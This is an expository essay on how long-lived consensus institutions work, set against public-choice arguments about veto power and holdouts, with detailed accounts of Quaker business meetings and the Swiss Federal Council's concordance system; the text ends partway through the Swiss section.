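# Long-lived consensus institutions: Quaker meetings, Swiss concordance and Japanese ringi

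## What is a consensus rule, and why would one expect it to fail?

In consensus decision-making, a group adopts a proposal only once no member is set against it, so a majority cannot overrule the rest. Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, finds the practice in intergovernmental bodies, expert advisory committees and the assemblies of protest movements. Economists' standard argument against it is that agreement among many people is slow, and that a member who can block a decision can demand something in return for not blocking it.

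Some institutions have nonetheless kept consensus, or something close to it, for decades or centuries. Quakers, members of a Christian movement that began in seventeenth-century England, run their business meetings without voting. The main Swiss parties share the federal government and negotiate laws among themselves, a practice called concordance. Many Japanese companies and ministries use ringi, in which a written proposal circulates for approval up and across the organisation.

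### Agreeing, standing aside and blocking

Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes if no member blocks it, even if some do not support it. A unanimity rule requires every member to vote for the proposal.

Suppose five people share a house and one of them proposes getting a dog. Three want the dog, the fourth would rather not have one but can live with it, and the fifth has no opinion. The last two keep quiet. The proposal would fail under a unanimity rule, since only three of the five voted for it. It passes under a consensus rule because the two quiet housemates stood aside, meaning they let the proposal pass without supporting it. If the fourth had said no because she is allergic, that would have been a block (or veto), an objection by one member that stops a proposal. The house would then have kept the status quo, the arrangement that stays in force when a group fails to agree.

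A great deal depends on who likes the status quo. A housemate who is happy without a dog can keep the house that way indefinitely by saying no each time the question comes up. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likens someone who defends the status quo under unanimity to a dictator. If the question is instead whether to renew a lease that ends in June, all five housemates have to move out unless they agree. A block then hurts the blocker too, so she has a reason to settle.

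Groups that practise consensus rarely stop at one round. *Consensual decision-making* (Polletta, 2011) describes the usual cycle, in which somebody makes a proposal, a facilitator calls for consensus, and those present agree, stand aside or object. The group then discusses the objections, may amend the proposal, and calls for consensus again. The aim, according to the Seeds for Change guide *Consensus Decision Making*, is a solution that everyone supports "or at least can live with".

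The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino has tried to identify what ends such a discussion. In an interview with Novak, *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives ?*, he describes a committee talking until one member, usually someone with a little authority such as the chair, proposes in a more solemn tone what seems to be the conclusion. A few people voice approval, most say nothing, and the proposal immediately becomes the decision. If anyone objects, however discreetly, the proposal is dropped and the discussion resumes.

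So options come up one at a time, whereas a vote would compare them, and the discussion stops when everybody notices that nobody has protested. Silence counts as consent, whether the silent person agrees, has reservations, doesn't know what ought to be done, defers to a colleague, or disagrees but can't find an argument that the others would accept. A group can therefore decide without anyone learning who wanted what.

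Urfalino calls the rule "apparent consensus" because an onlooker can observe only that no one voices disagreement, as an essay on openDemocracy explains. The phrase fits the outcome at least as well, since an apparent consensus is a decision that passed although at least one member stood aside. In a later article, *The Rule of Non-Opposition*, he gives the rule a plainer name and argues that it suits groups that want to decide without dividing.

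Participants and observers both misread this rule. Urfalino first found it described in work by the political scientists Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff, who had followed a party in one Swiss canton for a year and attended nearly all its meetings. About a third of the roughly two hundred decisions fitted none of the categories they had prepared. From 1978 until 2000, the members of the French commission that authorises medicines thought they were deciding by unanimity, but in Urfalino's view they were deciding by non-opposition. An institution's description of its own rule is therefore weak evidence of what the rule is.

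An objection also does not always stop a decision. Krick notes that many groups with a consensus rule keep majority voting in reserve, so a member who keeps objecting brings on a vote that she may lose. In June 2014 the British prime minister David Cameron threatened to veto the European Council's choice of a new president for the European Commission. The Council held a qualified-majority vote and approved the choice, with only Cameron and Hungary's Viktor Orbán opposed. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement also provides for a vote when consensus fails, but in practice its members never use that provision, so an objection there does block a decision. Krick adds that this is more true for some members than for others.

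### The cost of needing everyone

Buchanan and Tullock made the economists' case against unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding work of public choice, the field that applies economic reasoning to politics. They imagine a person choosing a decision rule for her group before she knows which side she will be on in later disputes. The rule is the number K of the group's N members who must agree before the group acts.

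A member of a group faces external costs, the losses she bears when others decide against her interest. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* begins with K = 1, where K is the number of members who must agree, so any single member can commit the whole group. If any resident may order street repairs and the town pays from property tax, each resident will order repairs to his own street while paying only a small share of the bill, and the town will spend far too much on roads. As K rises, fewer decisions go against the member's interest. At K = N, when all N members must agree, external costs fall to zero because she will not consent to a loss that she can prevent.

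Decision costs run the other way. These are the time, the effort and the missed gains that go into reaching agreement, and they grow with K, slowly at first and very fast near N. If C(K) stands for her expected external costs and D(K) for her expected decision costs, the best rule for her is the K that makes the sum

C(K) + D(K)

as small as possible. At that point one more signature would save her as much in external costs as it would add in decision costs. Nothing in the argument favours 51%; the best K depends on the two curves, and it can differ from one kind of decision to another.

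Buchanan and Tullock show in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that unanimity would always be the best rule if there were no decision costs, because winners can pay losers. If a factory's smoke does its neighbours more harm than a smoke filter costs, some tax on the neighbours would pay for the filter and leave everybody better off, so everybody would vote for it. If no such scheme could win everyone's agreement even with free bargaining, they conclude that the smoke was not a real external cost. The whole case against unanimity therefore rests on decision costs, curve D, and on why they rise so steeply as the number who must agree approaches the whole group.

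Agreement gets harder to reach as K, the number of votes required, approaches N, the number of members. The reason is holdouts, members who refuse a proposal that would benefit them in order to get better terms. When K is well below N, a member who asks too much gets nothing, because the others can get the vote they need from someone else. When K equals N, the group needs every member's consent, so no one can be replaced. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 10 from a shared road, and one of them refuses to sign. The other nine stand to lose 90 between them, so he can demand nearly 90 on top of his own 10 and still leave them slightly better off than with no road. Each of the ten can make the same demand, but the total gain is only 100, so the demands cannot all be met.

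Requiring slightly less than unanimity takes most of this power away. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a zoning rule under which owners of 20% of the nearby property can block a change in a plot's permitted use, so the applicant needs the consent of about four-fifths of the neighbours. A stubborn owner offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, for fear that too few others will join his protest.

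Larger groups make failure more likely. In a bargain between two people, whoever refuses knows that refusing ends the deal and loses him his own share. With more parties, each one feels less responsible for failure, is less sure that the others will agree, and is more reluctant to compromise.

Buchanan and Tullock make two different predictions about how a unanimity rule would fail. In their chapter on constitutions they predict deadlock, since agreement would normally be "almost impossible". In their later chapter on decision costs they predict very long meetings, in which rational bargainers eventually reach an efficient deal but may use up more in bargaining than the deal was worth. In either case a sensible member would replace unanimity with a rule that made decisions easier, but a researcher who looked only for deadlock could miss the second kind of failure. Buchanan and Tullock allow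 for an exception in a note, since people who enjoy political discussion for its own sake will give less weight to the time and effort it takes.

### The arithmetic of universal acceptance

Honest disagreement can block consensus even if nobody bargains. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Then all n members accept it with probability 0.95ⁿ. If the group keeps trying new proposals of the same quality, it will need an average of 1/0.95ⁿ proposals to pass one.

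| Members | Chance that all accept | Average number of proposals until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 169 |

For a group of 100 to pass proposals as often as the group of seven, each member would have to accept with a probability of about 99.6%. Under a rule that asks for 80 of the 100, the same proposals would pass practically every time. Allowing just one dissenter in the group of 20 raises the chance of passing from 36% to 74%. Flater discusses this variant, unanimity minus a constant, and reports finding no definitive example of its use, only an unsourced claim that larger Masonic lodges require two black balls to keep a candidate out.

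Standing aside also helps, because a consensus rule only requires that no member blocks the proposal. Suppose each of seven members independently supports a proposal with probability 0.80, stands aside with probability 0.15 and blocks with probability 0.05. The proposal passes 21% of the time under a unanimity rule and 70% of the time under a consensus rule. This allows a somewhat larger group to reach decisions, but with 100 members and the same 5% chance that each one blocks, a proposal would pass less than 1% of the time.

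The figures in the table hold only if members decide independently and neither their preferences nor the proposal changes. In an institution that lasts, at least one of these assumptions must be false. If members think alike, their decisions are not independent, and in the extreme case a group of 100 accepts a proposal as often as one person does, 95% of the time. Discussion may also win over a doubter. Krick, following the political theorist Bernard Manin, supposes that people often arrive with incomplete and incoherent preferences and form them during the debate. Finally, if the group can rewrite the proposal, it can cut a clause that a member objects to, as happens in Polletta's cycle.

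Rewriting a proposal can resolve honest disagreement, but it also brings back the problem of holdouts. Once members learn that an objection can win an amendment, even those content with the proposal have a reason to object. A group that amends freely therefore needs some other way to keep its members from abusing the privilege.

### Why some groups might keep the rule anyway

Four explanations are worth testing. Members may share values, so that a proposal that suits one of them mostly suits them all. The stakes may be too small for the losers of an argument to find a block worthwhile. Members may hold back from a block that would benefit them now, because it would hurt them later or because a norm forbids it. Or they may bargain before the meeting, so that a proposal that would have been blocked has already been changed or dropped by the time anyone asks for agreement.

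More than one of these can be true of the same institution, and in every case the minutes of a meeting show a proposal, no objection and a decision. Other evidence should differ. If values explain the consensus, members should have few private disagreements to report. If restraint explains it, they should remember objections they didn't raise. If the bargaining happens early, there should be abandoned drafts.

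Buchanan and Tullock's argument also makes the first two explanations, small stakes and shared values, less obvious than they sound. They expect people to insist on near-unanimity over the gravest matters, such as changes to property rights, because a hostile decision there could ruin them. Small stakes therefore make consensus easier to reach but also less necessary. Similarly, a homogeneous community can easily use an inclusive rule but has little need of one, while members of a divided community badly want vetoes but would find the bargaining too burdensome. Buchanan and Tullock advise divided countries to leave more to private arrangement, and they name Switzerland as one of these countries, alongside India and the United States.

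The question also matters to the theory of agents, which studies how anything that makes choices does or should choose. Theorists sometimes model an agent as a composite of subagents, which act together but have their own preferences. If every subagent has a veto, the composite has incomplete preferences, meaning that when its subagents disagree about two options, it neither ranks one above the other nor treats them as equally good. In textbook theory, a rational agent has a complete ranking of its options. If groups of veto-holders always give up their vetoes eventually, such a composite is only a stage on the way to an ordinary agent with one ranking, but if some groups keep them, it may be a stable type of agent.

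None of the three human cases follows the rule in the table exactly, and they differ in who can block a decision, who has the last word and what happens when there is no agreement. Managers along the route of a ringi document can hold it up or send it back to its drafter, but a senior executive gives final approval. No single Swiss party can formally veto a law, but voters can reject in a referendum what all the main parties have agreed, and then the old law stays. In a Quaker meeting, any member present may object. The clerk, who presides, weighs what people have said and states the sense of the meeting, a judgment that holds if those present accept it. If they don't, the matter usually waits. Quakers may also dislike the word "consensus", since Flater quotes a current book of Quaker discipline that denies they are seeking one.

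## How do Quaker meetings decide without voting?

Quakers, who call one another Friends, number about 340,000 worldwide. Their local congregation is the monthly meeting, named for the business session its members hold each month. Several monthly meetings make up a quarterly meeting, and a yearly meeting brings together the Friends of a large region once a year. In *Beyond Majority Rule* (1983), a study of how Friends make decisions, the Jesuit priest Michael Sheeran compares the monthly meeting to a parish and the yearly meeting to a diocese with only advisory powers.

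Friends do not vote at any of these levels. Many of them worship by sitting in silence until someone feels moved to speak, and they treat a business meeting as the same kind of worship. They believe that God has a will for the group, that the group can find it by searching together, and that anyone in the room may voice it. Friends in Britain hold roughly 7,000 local and area business meetings a year, according to *A Cognitive Science Analysis of the Quaker Business Method* (Cheng, 2019).

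### From the agenda to the minute

Before a meeting, the clerk, whom the members appoint to preside, draws up an agenda with help from committees. Under New England Yearly Meeting's *Faith & Practice*, the clerk tells members in advance about anything complicated or controversial. If a question looks difficult, the meeting may first hold a threshing session, where people air their views without expecting to reach a decision. The clerk may also draft parts of the minutes beforehand. According to Quakers NZ's *Decision making*, these drafts normally cover only facts and background, so that they don't anticipate the decision.

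The session opens with silence, then the clerk or a committee member introduces an item. Those who want to speak signal to the clerk and wait, leaving a pause after the previous speaker. They address the clerk, not each other. In *Decision-Making in the Manner of Friends*, written for his Maryland meeting, Corl (2024) advises Friends to usually speak only once on an item and then leave their view with the group. Someone who agrees with an earlier speaker can say "That Friend speaks my mind." New England Friends are wary even of this, because a series of such remarks can become a veiled vote.

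Sheeran's *An Overview of Current Quaker Decision Making* and the chapters after it describe how the discussion develops. At first, people ask questions and try out ideas that they may not hold. Sheeran mistook some of these remarks for serious objections, but the speakers' neighbours later told him that everyone had understood them as tentative. As the discussion goes on, someone speaks more firmly, others follow, and people begin to give their considered judgment.

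When the clerk thinks the group has reached agreement, she writes a short statement of it, called a minute, while the others sit in silence, and then reads it aloud. Those present consider whether the minute fairly reports the general sense of the discussion and whether they can accept it. The answers can differ, as when Sheeran heard Friends say that a minute pleased them but went further than the group was willing to go. If nobody objects, the minute stands as the decision. New Zealand Friends settle the wording there and then. A later meeting may decide differently, but it may not alter the record.

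Quaker meetings decide much like the committees Urfalino describes, where the chair states a conclusion in a solemn tone and nobody protests. Friends also put the conclusion in writing, which gives a doubter something definite to object to.

If people object, the clerk or anyone else can ask for silence. If that doesn't help, the clerk usually writes a minute recording that the meeting has not reached unity, and postpones the matter, often for a month. People on both sides may meet in the meantime. In New England the clerk can also write a "minute of exercise", which sets out the range of views without choosing between them. The meeting drops some matters after they have come back several times. If a decision cannot wait, the meeting may hand it to a small committee, as Matthias Drake, a former clerk, explains in Friends Journal's *Beyond Consensus* (1986).

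Elton Trueblood, a Quaker writer, described a meeting whose burial ground had filled up. Some members wanted to enlarge it because they thought it unfair to give space to some families and refuse it to others. Others objected that a school using the same grounds would lose part of its playground and that nearby houses would become less desirable. Feelings ran high on both sides. On the first evening the clerk wrote no minute, and the matter rested for a month. Reaching a decision took six months. By then several people had softened what they had said, and the meeting agreed to enlarge the ground just enough for its existing members, make other arrangements for the future, and leave the playground unharmed. Trueblood reported that the members felt they had found the best plan, not a weak compromise.

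An outsider might well call it a good compromise. Each side got the part it cared about most, and the limit on future burials assured the school's defenders that they wouldn't face the same request again. The six-month delay mattered because tempers cooled, and it did little harm unless someone died and needed burial in that time.

### Why Friends speak of unity

Friends trace the procedure to the first decades of their movement. In 1662 Edward Burrough, an early Quaker preacher, told Friends in London to conduct their business without "needless, unnecessary and fruitless discourses" or "hot contests", and without behaving like two parties striving for control. He wanted "a general mutual concord, in assenting together as one man", rather than "deciding affairs by the greater vote".

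Deciding without a vote may be older than the Quakers. A letter about the congregation of John Smyth, an English Baptist who moved to Amsterdam in 1607, describes business meetings in which nothing was to go "by number or plurality of voices". Sheeran, who quotes the letter in an appendix to his book, found no document showing that the practice reached George Fox, the founder of Quakerism. But Fox preached among Baptists in the late 1640s, and Sheeran thinks they may have influenced him.

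Friends today mostly call the agreement they seek "unity." Sheeran explains that "unanimity" suggests everyone is satisfied, which is often untrue, while "consensus" suggests that a large majority is enough, which Friends do not believe. He would have preferred Burrough's word, "concord," because it suggests harmony, in which people sing different notes.

Many Friends also distinguish their practice from consensus on religious grounds. Corl, following the Quaker clerk Arthur Larrabee, writes that people seeking consensus ask what they can agree to, while Friends ask how they are being led. A person who takes Larrabee's question seriously has less reason to defend her opening position and less reason to be ashamed of dropping it. Observers cannot tell whether God leads the meeting, but they can check whether people who expect to be led give way more readily, and whether they reach something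 better than a compromise.

Sheeran's evidence on whether Quaker meetings avoid compromise is mixed. In 1967 someone defaced a meeting house near Philadelphia after a visiting Quaker had publicly called for an end to the Vietnam War. Many members wanted newspaper coverage, but one strongly opposed it. After several long silences, the objector proposed asking the newspapers to invite local churches to a "paint-in" at the building, and everybody liked the idea. In another meeting, a peace committee wanted to publish a photograph of a vigil against the war. After three sessions the members accepted a weaker alternative, mainly because it was less offensive to those uneasy about opposing the war. A researcher who studied a Chicago meeting in 1952 said he had never seen Friends resort to compromise. Sheeran thought this was too generous and called compromise an occasional exception.

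### How much can one objector do?

Sheeran came to Philadelphia because Jesuits were trying to revive a similar procedure and kept failing. According to the preface and foreword to *Beyond Majority Rule*, he watched local meetings and the sessions of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting between 1973 and 1975 and interviewed about 150 of its members. He admired what he saw, and Philadelphia Yearly Meeting encouraged the book's publication. He was an outsider looking for a method to copy, so the successes he reports deserve some caution, while the failures are more persuasive because he had no reason to want them.

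Sheeran found that Friends express dissent in degrees, although Quaker folklore held that one person could stop anything. In the mildest and most common form, a Friend says that she disagrees but does not wish to stand in the way, and the group goes ahead at once. She can tell herself that she never approved the plan, but she also tends to feel some responsibility for making it work, because she could have delayed it and chose not to. Some Friends criticise a proposal harshly because they know they can withdraw gracefully in this way.

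A stronger step is to ask the clerk to "minute me as opposed". The meeting can still proceed, but more hesitantly. Sheeran found very few current cases, one of them on the board of Pendle Hill, a Quaker study centre near Philadelphia. The board had decided not to approve of unmarried students or staff living together, but to let the administrators make exceptions. One member asked to have his dissent recorded in the minute, four others joined him, and the clerk had to explain to some people that this was proper. None of the five wanted to stop the decision. The decision drew less criticism among Friends than one might have expected, which Sheeran suspects was because the doubt was openly recorded.

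Finally, a Friend may say that she is unable to unite with the proposal and will not stand aside. The meeting usually postpones the decision, and respected members visit her to find out why she objects, which Friends call labouring with her. Often the difficulty turns out to concern a detail, or she becomes willing to stand aside once people she trusts have understood her and still disagree. The pressure on her grows with each postponement. If she holds out, the meeting can judge the objection frivolous and proceed, but it is much more common to keep waiting. Many of Sheeran's interviewees told him, "We won't solve this one until we have a good Quaker funeral or two."

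Members can also dissent by staying away. One member of a Quaker school's board opposed inviting the parents of non-Quaker pupils to join the board. She told a colleague that she would have had to object if she had gone to the meeting, so she didn't go. The others noticed her absence and went ahead.

How long a meeting will wait depends on how far the objection seems to rest on principle, how urgent the matter is, how many people object and how much the others respect them. Sheeran called these factors a nightmare for social scientists, because any of them can settle one case and be irrelevant in the next. Friends weigh objections in this way, so a block works only if the others take it seriously. This helps to explain how a meeting of several hundred people can function, when firm vetoes would stop almost everything in a group that size.

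Current books of guidance do not give individuals a veto. New England Friends hold that an individual "never has the power to prevent the meeting from acting". The meeting has to judge whether an objection has enough spiritual weight to make it wait or abandon the plan. If it proceeds anyway, the minute records that a Friend could not unite, without naming her. New Zealand Friends allow a meeting to accept a minute over an objection that appears to lack substance, but only very rarely and with extreme care. *On "Standing in the Way"*, in Friends Journal, describes the right to hold up a decision as a privilege that the community grants to someone whose integrity it trusts. It says inactive members and newcomers are wrong to think that each of them has a veto.

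Corl denies that any individual can veto a decision, but soon afterwards writes that someone who refuses to stand aside can prevent the meeting from moving forward. In *The Quaker-Decision Process and The Art of Clerking*, Bernard (2022) warns newcomers that meetings may differ slightly in what they mean by "standing aside" and "standing in the way".

Letting the meeting judge the weight of an objection has an obvious weakness, since the judges are the people whose plan the objector is holding up. A member with a good reputation has something like a veto, while one the others find tiresome can only speak and cause a short delay. This is unequal treatment by the standard of a strict consensus rule, but it also removes much of the holdout's power, because anyone who objects to extract a concession will soon lose the reputation that made her objections count.

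### The clerk and the weighty Friend

Friends describe the clerk as the servant of the meeting, but the clerk has considerable power, deciding when to propose a minute and what goes into it. At its 1975 session, Philadelphia Yearly Meeting discussed its staff budget. A small group from one monthly meeting complained that the budget had risen ten years in a row and that their meeting would have to dismiss its only full-time employee to pay its share. They also thought the staff put too much effort into social work in the city. Most speakers disagreed.

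It was late, and several hundred people were in the room. The clerk announced that the budget had clearly passed, and that a later meeting would consider whether richer monthly meetings could pay more. One objector called out that he did not see how the meeting had approved a budget that a number of those present did not approve. The clerk replied that the only real dispute was over how to divide the cost, which he had just left to the later meeting. The man said no more, though the clerk had not addressed his complaint about the social work.

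Experienced Friends told Sheeran that the clerk had judged the mood of the meeting correctly but moved too fast. They said that if he had declared an impasse and asked for silence, the objectors would have stood aside, since they had only wanted to make their disagreement known. Some of the objectors said weeks later that they were content with the outcome, but a number of Friends still had strong opinions about the affair months afterwards. Sheeran concluded that withdrawing an objection lets the people who lost the argument join the decision, and that the clerk had denied them that chance. The clerk had overridden an open objection, and nobody reversed him.

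Some members other than the clerk also have extra influence. Friends call such a member a "weighty Friend", half in jest, but some of them think it is sound practice to give these members' words more weight. In *Quaker Decision Making*, written for Friends in the more traditional, pastor-led branch of the movement, Hinshaw (2024) tells participants to expect to defer to weighty Friends and tells clerks that they may give those Friends' views greater weight. He also tells members to stand aside or disapprove only in extreme circumstances.

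Sheeran saw how Quaker meetings enforce their manners. When someone made a bombastic speech, the next speakers ignored it, and over coffee Sheeran would hear that the speaker should know better than to talk like that. Friends wryly call this the "Philadelphia Treatment". In a kinder version, when a shy person stumbled through a remark, a respected member would take up the point, and several people would thank the speaker afterwards. In some meetings, though, an old guard was cool to newcomers, or one dominant person kept the others quiet.

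More recent research suggests that this persists. In spring 2017, Allen interviewed twenty Quakers in the north of England about weighty Friends for *Exploring Quaker Organising to Consider the Possibilities for Relational Leadership* (2019). British Friends expect people to change roles about every three years so that nobody is in charge for long. Allen found that influence could still become quite fixed, and that the lack of a formal hierarchy made it subtler and so harder to challenge when it caused trouble. Everyone he interviewed had volunteered. Thirteen were over sixty, which he considers fairly representative of British Quakers.

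### Does it work without Quakers?

Quakers founded Swarthmore College, near Philadelphia, but its faculty came to be largely non-Quaker. Burton Clark, whose account Sheeran quotes, found that faculty meetings still made decisions in much the Quaker way. The chairman did not usually ask for a vote, and nobody demanded one. People talked until it was clear which way most of them leaned, and then the minority often gave way if the general direction seemed reasonable to them. If a strong minority did not give way, the faculty put the question off, argued about it in corridors for days or weeks, and then tried again or dropped it.

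People can follow the procedure without sharing the theology, at least when they work together every day, share a profession and expect to see each other next year. Some Friends told Sheeran that the method worked better at the American Friends Service Committee, a relief organisation where most of the staff who took part in decisions were not Quakers, than in their own monthly meetings. One of them explained that colleagues there knew each other well enough to give a far-fetched idea a serious hearing. But his monthly meeting had gone through a shattering quarrel over Black separatist groups, in which many people who had never worshipped there "came out of the woodwork".

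The method also broke down among people who officially used it. At Pendle Hill in the late 1960s and early 1970s, students and staff demanded seats on the governing bodies because they distrusted the board, and the board resented them for it. After about five years of these demands, the board admitted two staff members and two students, and one board member recalled their "inquisitorial belligerence". Sheeran's examples all suggest that knowing and trusting one another matters more than membership. For the same reason, he rejects comparisons with the unanimous consent of the US Senate or the silent approvals of United Nations committees, where nobody has to take the group's point of view.

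Cheng offers a secular explanation of how Friends could have developed a good method even if they were wrong about why it works. Each meeting is fairly free to vary its practice, tends to keep what succeeds, and passes it on to neighbouring meetings. Over three centuries, this amounts to a kind of natural selection. Cheng also argues, from cognitive theory rather than observation of meetings, that the resulting habits may counter known weaknesses in human reasoning. He mentions the common criticism that Quaker business meetings take longer than secular committee meetings, which Buchanan and Tullock would have expected.

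### What happened when the stakes were high

A board member of the American Friends Service Committee told Sheeran that its decision to ship penicillin to North Vietnam, which broke US law and put its tax exemption at risk, was a good example of the Quaker method. The trouble came over ordinary matters: "property, budgets, graveyards." Members of a relief organisation presumably agreed about providing relief during a war. Slavery was a harder test for the Quakers of colonial Pennsylvania, because it was a serious question on which Friends had opposing interests.

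In 1688 four men in Germantown, a settlement of Dutch and German immigrants near Philadelphia, sent their monthly meeting a written protest against slavery. They asked how Christians who feared being captured and enslaved by the Turks could do the same to Africans. The monthly meeting found the matter too weighty to deal with and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting declined to judge the matter, saying that it affected too many other places.

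In 1696 the yearly meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. It repeated and extended this advice over the following decades, while slaveholders remained members in good standing. In 1754 it published a letter against buying and keeping slaves. Four years later it agreed to exclude members who bought or sold slaves from business meetings, and sent a committee to visit slaveholders at home. In 1776 it told the monthly meetings to disown, or expel, those who still refused to free the people they held.

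The delay took two forms, and John Woolman, a New Jersey Quaker who spent much of his life persuading Friends to give up slaves, described both in his *Journal*. In 1757 he attended the yearly meeting in Virginia, whose members had weakened a question they put to local meetings each year about buying imported slaves, so that it covered only people who bought them to trade. Woolman spoke against the change. The others listened and "none made any objection by way of reply", but the weaker wording passed, according to an extract from the *Journal* that New England Yearly Meeting reprints. Woolman in effect stood aside, deciding that it was not his duty to press the point because even the weaker version went further than Virginia Friends had gone before.

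A year later, at the Philadelphia session that agreed to act, nobody openly defended slaveholding. Some Friends argued for patience, saying that stronger measures would upset many members and that God might open a way in time. Quakers ordinarily give this advice on hard questions. It had given tempers time to cool in the burial-ground case, but here it protected people who benefited from slaveholding.

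Eighty-eight years passed between the Germantown protest of 1688 and the ban. Each postponement harmed enslaved people, who had no seat in the meeting. In their economic case for unanimity, Buchanan and Tullock say that external costs fall to zero once everyone must agree, but "everyone" means the members. A unanimity rule can therefore protect members from one another while letting them go on harming people outside the group.

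Voting would not necessarily have ended slavery sooner. Many of the men who led the yearly meeting in its early decades owned slaves, and a vote in 1688 would very likely have gone against the Germantown protest and perhaps settled the matter for a generation. Pennsylvania's legislature, which did vote, passed a law for gradual abolition only in 1780. Among Friends, the visits convinced many slaveholders, and fewer of the leading members held slaves by the 1750s. The yearly meeting eventually expelled those who still refused to free their slaves, so it reached unity partly by changing who belonged.

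### Separation

Friends who cannot unite with a decision can also leave, and some have done so from early on. In the 1670s a group around John Wilkinson and John Story resisted the central meetings' growing authority over individual conscience and broke away. The Friends who remained found it easier to agree.

The largest separation among American Quakers began in Philadelphia in April 1827. Elias Hicks, an elderly farmer and minister from Long Island, taught that the inward light mattered more than scripture or doctrine. The Orthodox, who included many of the city's elders, thought he was denying Christianity and had tried to stop him from preaching in their meetings. By the time the yearly meeting gathered, the dispute centered on the choice of a clerk, who states the meeting's decisions. Hicks's supporters wanted John Comly. The representatives could not agree on a new clerk, so the Orthodox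 clerk, Samuel Bettle, stayed in office.

The Hicksites withdrew and formed their own yearly meeting, which turned out to have most of the members in the region. A vote might well have given them the clerkship, but without one, the existing clerk stayed in place because the meeting could not agree on a replacement. Separations followed in New York, Baltimore, Ohio and Indiana in 1828. In a later court case, a Hicksite spokesman denied that his side had seceded and said it had only restored the Society's government to its original principles. Philadelphia's two yearly meetings reunited in 1955, and Sheeran arrived to study the reunited meeting in 1973.

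Three yearly meetings broke up in the 2010s over same-sex relationships, and over whether a yearly meeting could discipline a local one that accepted them. In Indiana, the West Richmond meeting adopted a statement in 2008 welcoming gay and lesbian people, contrary to the yearly meeting's declared position. Neither side would give way, so the yearly meeting decided in 2011 to divide, and by 2013 the departing meetings had formed the New Association of Friends. North Carolina Yearly Meeting, which dated from the 1690s, lost congregations in a similar quarrel and agreed in 2017 to split into two bodies.

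Northwest Yearly Meeting, in the Pacific Northwest, split after its elders decided a question that Friends could not settle by waiting for agreement. In 2015 the elders expelled West Hills Friends, a congregation in Portland, Oregon, that had declared itself welcoming to gay members. The yearly meeting as a whole had not reached a sense of the meeting in favor of the expulsion, and many members objected. In 2017 the yearly meeting's leaders told other congregations that shared West Hills' position that they would also have to leave, and several of them joined West Hills in founding Sierra-Cascades Yearly Meeting.

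Separations have made it easier for the method to survive because each one sorted people into groups that agreed more closely and could go back to finding unity. The Hicksites and the Orthodox both continued to decide without voting, as did the new bodies in Indiana and Oregon. Groups could leave because a monthly meeting could carry on with its own members and often its own building. The people who left still lost friends, shared schools and sometimes property, which gave them a reason to accept many decisions they disliked before leaving.

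## What holds Swiss concordance together?

Quakers who could not accept a decision sometimes left and founded another yearly meeting, an option Swiss parties don't have. In 1847 the cantons, the states that make up Switzerland, fought a civil war over whether to have a central government, and the conservative, mostly Catholic side lost. The winners wrote the constitution of 1848 and held every seat in the national government for the next 43 years. Today, under concordance, their successors share the government with the losers' successors, socialists, and a right-wing party that campaigns against much of what the government does.

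### Seven seats and an unwritten formula

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, has seven members of equal rank. Every four years the two chambers of parliament, with 246 members between them, meet to elect the councillors by secret ballot, one seat at a time. Each councillor runs a ministry, and the presidency passes to a different one every year. Parliament can reject the Council's bills but cannot dismiss the Council, because Switzerland has no vote of confidence (Linder and Mueller 2021, *Consensus Democracy*).

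Since 1959 parliament has followed a custom, known as the magic formula, that divides the seats on the Federal Council among the four largest parties. No law fixes which parties get them. The Radicals (also called Free Democrats), the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats began with two each, and the Swiss People's Party, or SVP, then a smaller party rooted among farmers, had one. In 2003 the SVP took a seat from the Christian Democrats, whose successor is the Centre.

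| Party | Seats in 1959 | Seats since the 2023 vote | Votes in 2023 | Seats by the election-law method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVP | 1 | 2 | 27.9% | 3 |
| Social Democrats | 2 | 2 | 18.3% | 2 |
| Radicals | 2 | 2 | 14.3% | 1 |
| Centre (formerly Christian Democrats) | 2 | 1 | 14.1% | 1 |

The vote shares come from Peter (2024), in *Parliament opts for status quo in the Federal Council*. The last column is calculated using the rule for allocating a canton's seats in the larger chamber, which appears in the Swiss Parliament's *Political Rights. FA* (2024), a collection of federal statutes in English. Officials divide the total vote by the number of seats plus one, and a party gets a seat for each time the result fits into its vote. They award any remaining seats one by one, dividing each party's vote by one more than the seats it already has and giving the seat to the party with the highest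 result.

A proportional split of the seven seats among these four parties would give the SVP three and the Radicals only one. If the Greens, who won just under 10%, were included, they would take the Social Democrats' second seat. The magic formula is therefore only loosely proportional, and disputes about it are partly about what to count. The Christian Democrats have argued that seats in both chambers matter more than votes, which suits them because they do well in small Catholic cantons that have as many seats in the upper chamber as large ones.

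### What happens when the seven disagree

Official descriptions differ on how the Federal Council decides. A foreign ministry page, About Switzerland's *Political system* (2026), describes it as a body "whose decisions are made by consensus". The Swiss Federal Council's *Governing* makes a weaker claim, that members seek consensus and "an actual vote is rarely held".

The Government and Administration Organisation Act of 1997 provides for majority voting in the Federal Council. At least four of the seven councillors must be present, and a decision needs a majority and at least three votes. Members may abstain, and the president's vote counts double in a tie. Three councillors can therefore bind all seven, and no single councillor can block a decision. The Radicals and the SVP, with four seats between them, could outvote the other three whenever they agreed.

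Several rules make a vote less likely. Ministries present their proposals to the other councillors in writing before the meeting, and the Act makes the president responsible for seeking conciliation on controversial items. The Council also handles some 2,500 items a year, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council meeting*, which is too many to argue about most of them. Uncontested items go on an orange list, which members usually approve quickly. Politically important ones go on a white list, and the Council discusses them one by one, sometimes over several meetings. Most of the Council's consensus is probably just nobody objecting to items on the orange list.

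Under the principle of collegiality, the seven councillors decide as one body, and each must defend the decision in public, even if she opposed it and her party still does. This rule is stricter than the Quaker practice of standing aside, in which a Friend lets a decision pass but can still say she disagreed with it. Collegiality also makes losing a vote easier, because the Council meets in private and voters do not officially learn who lost.

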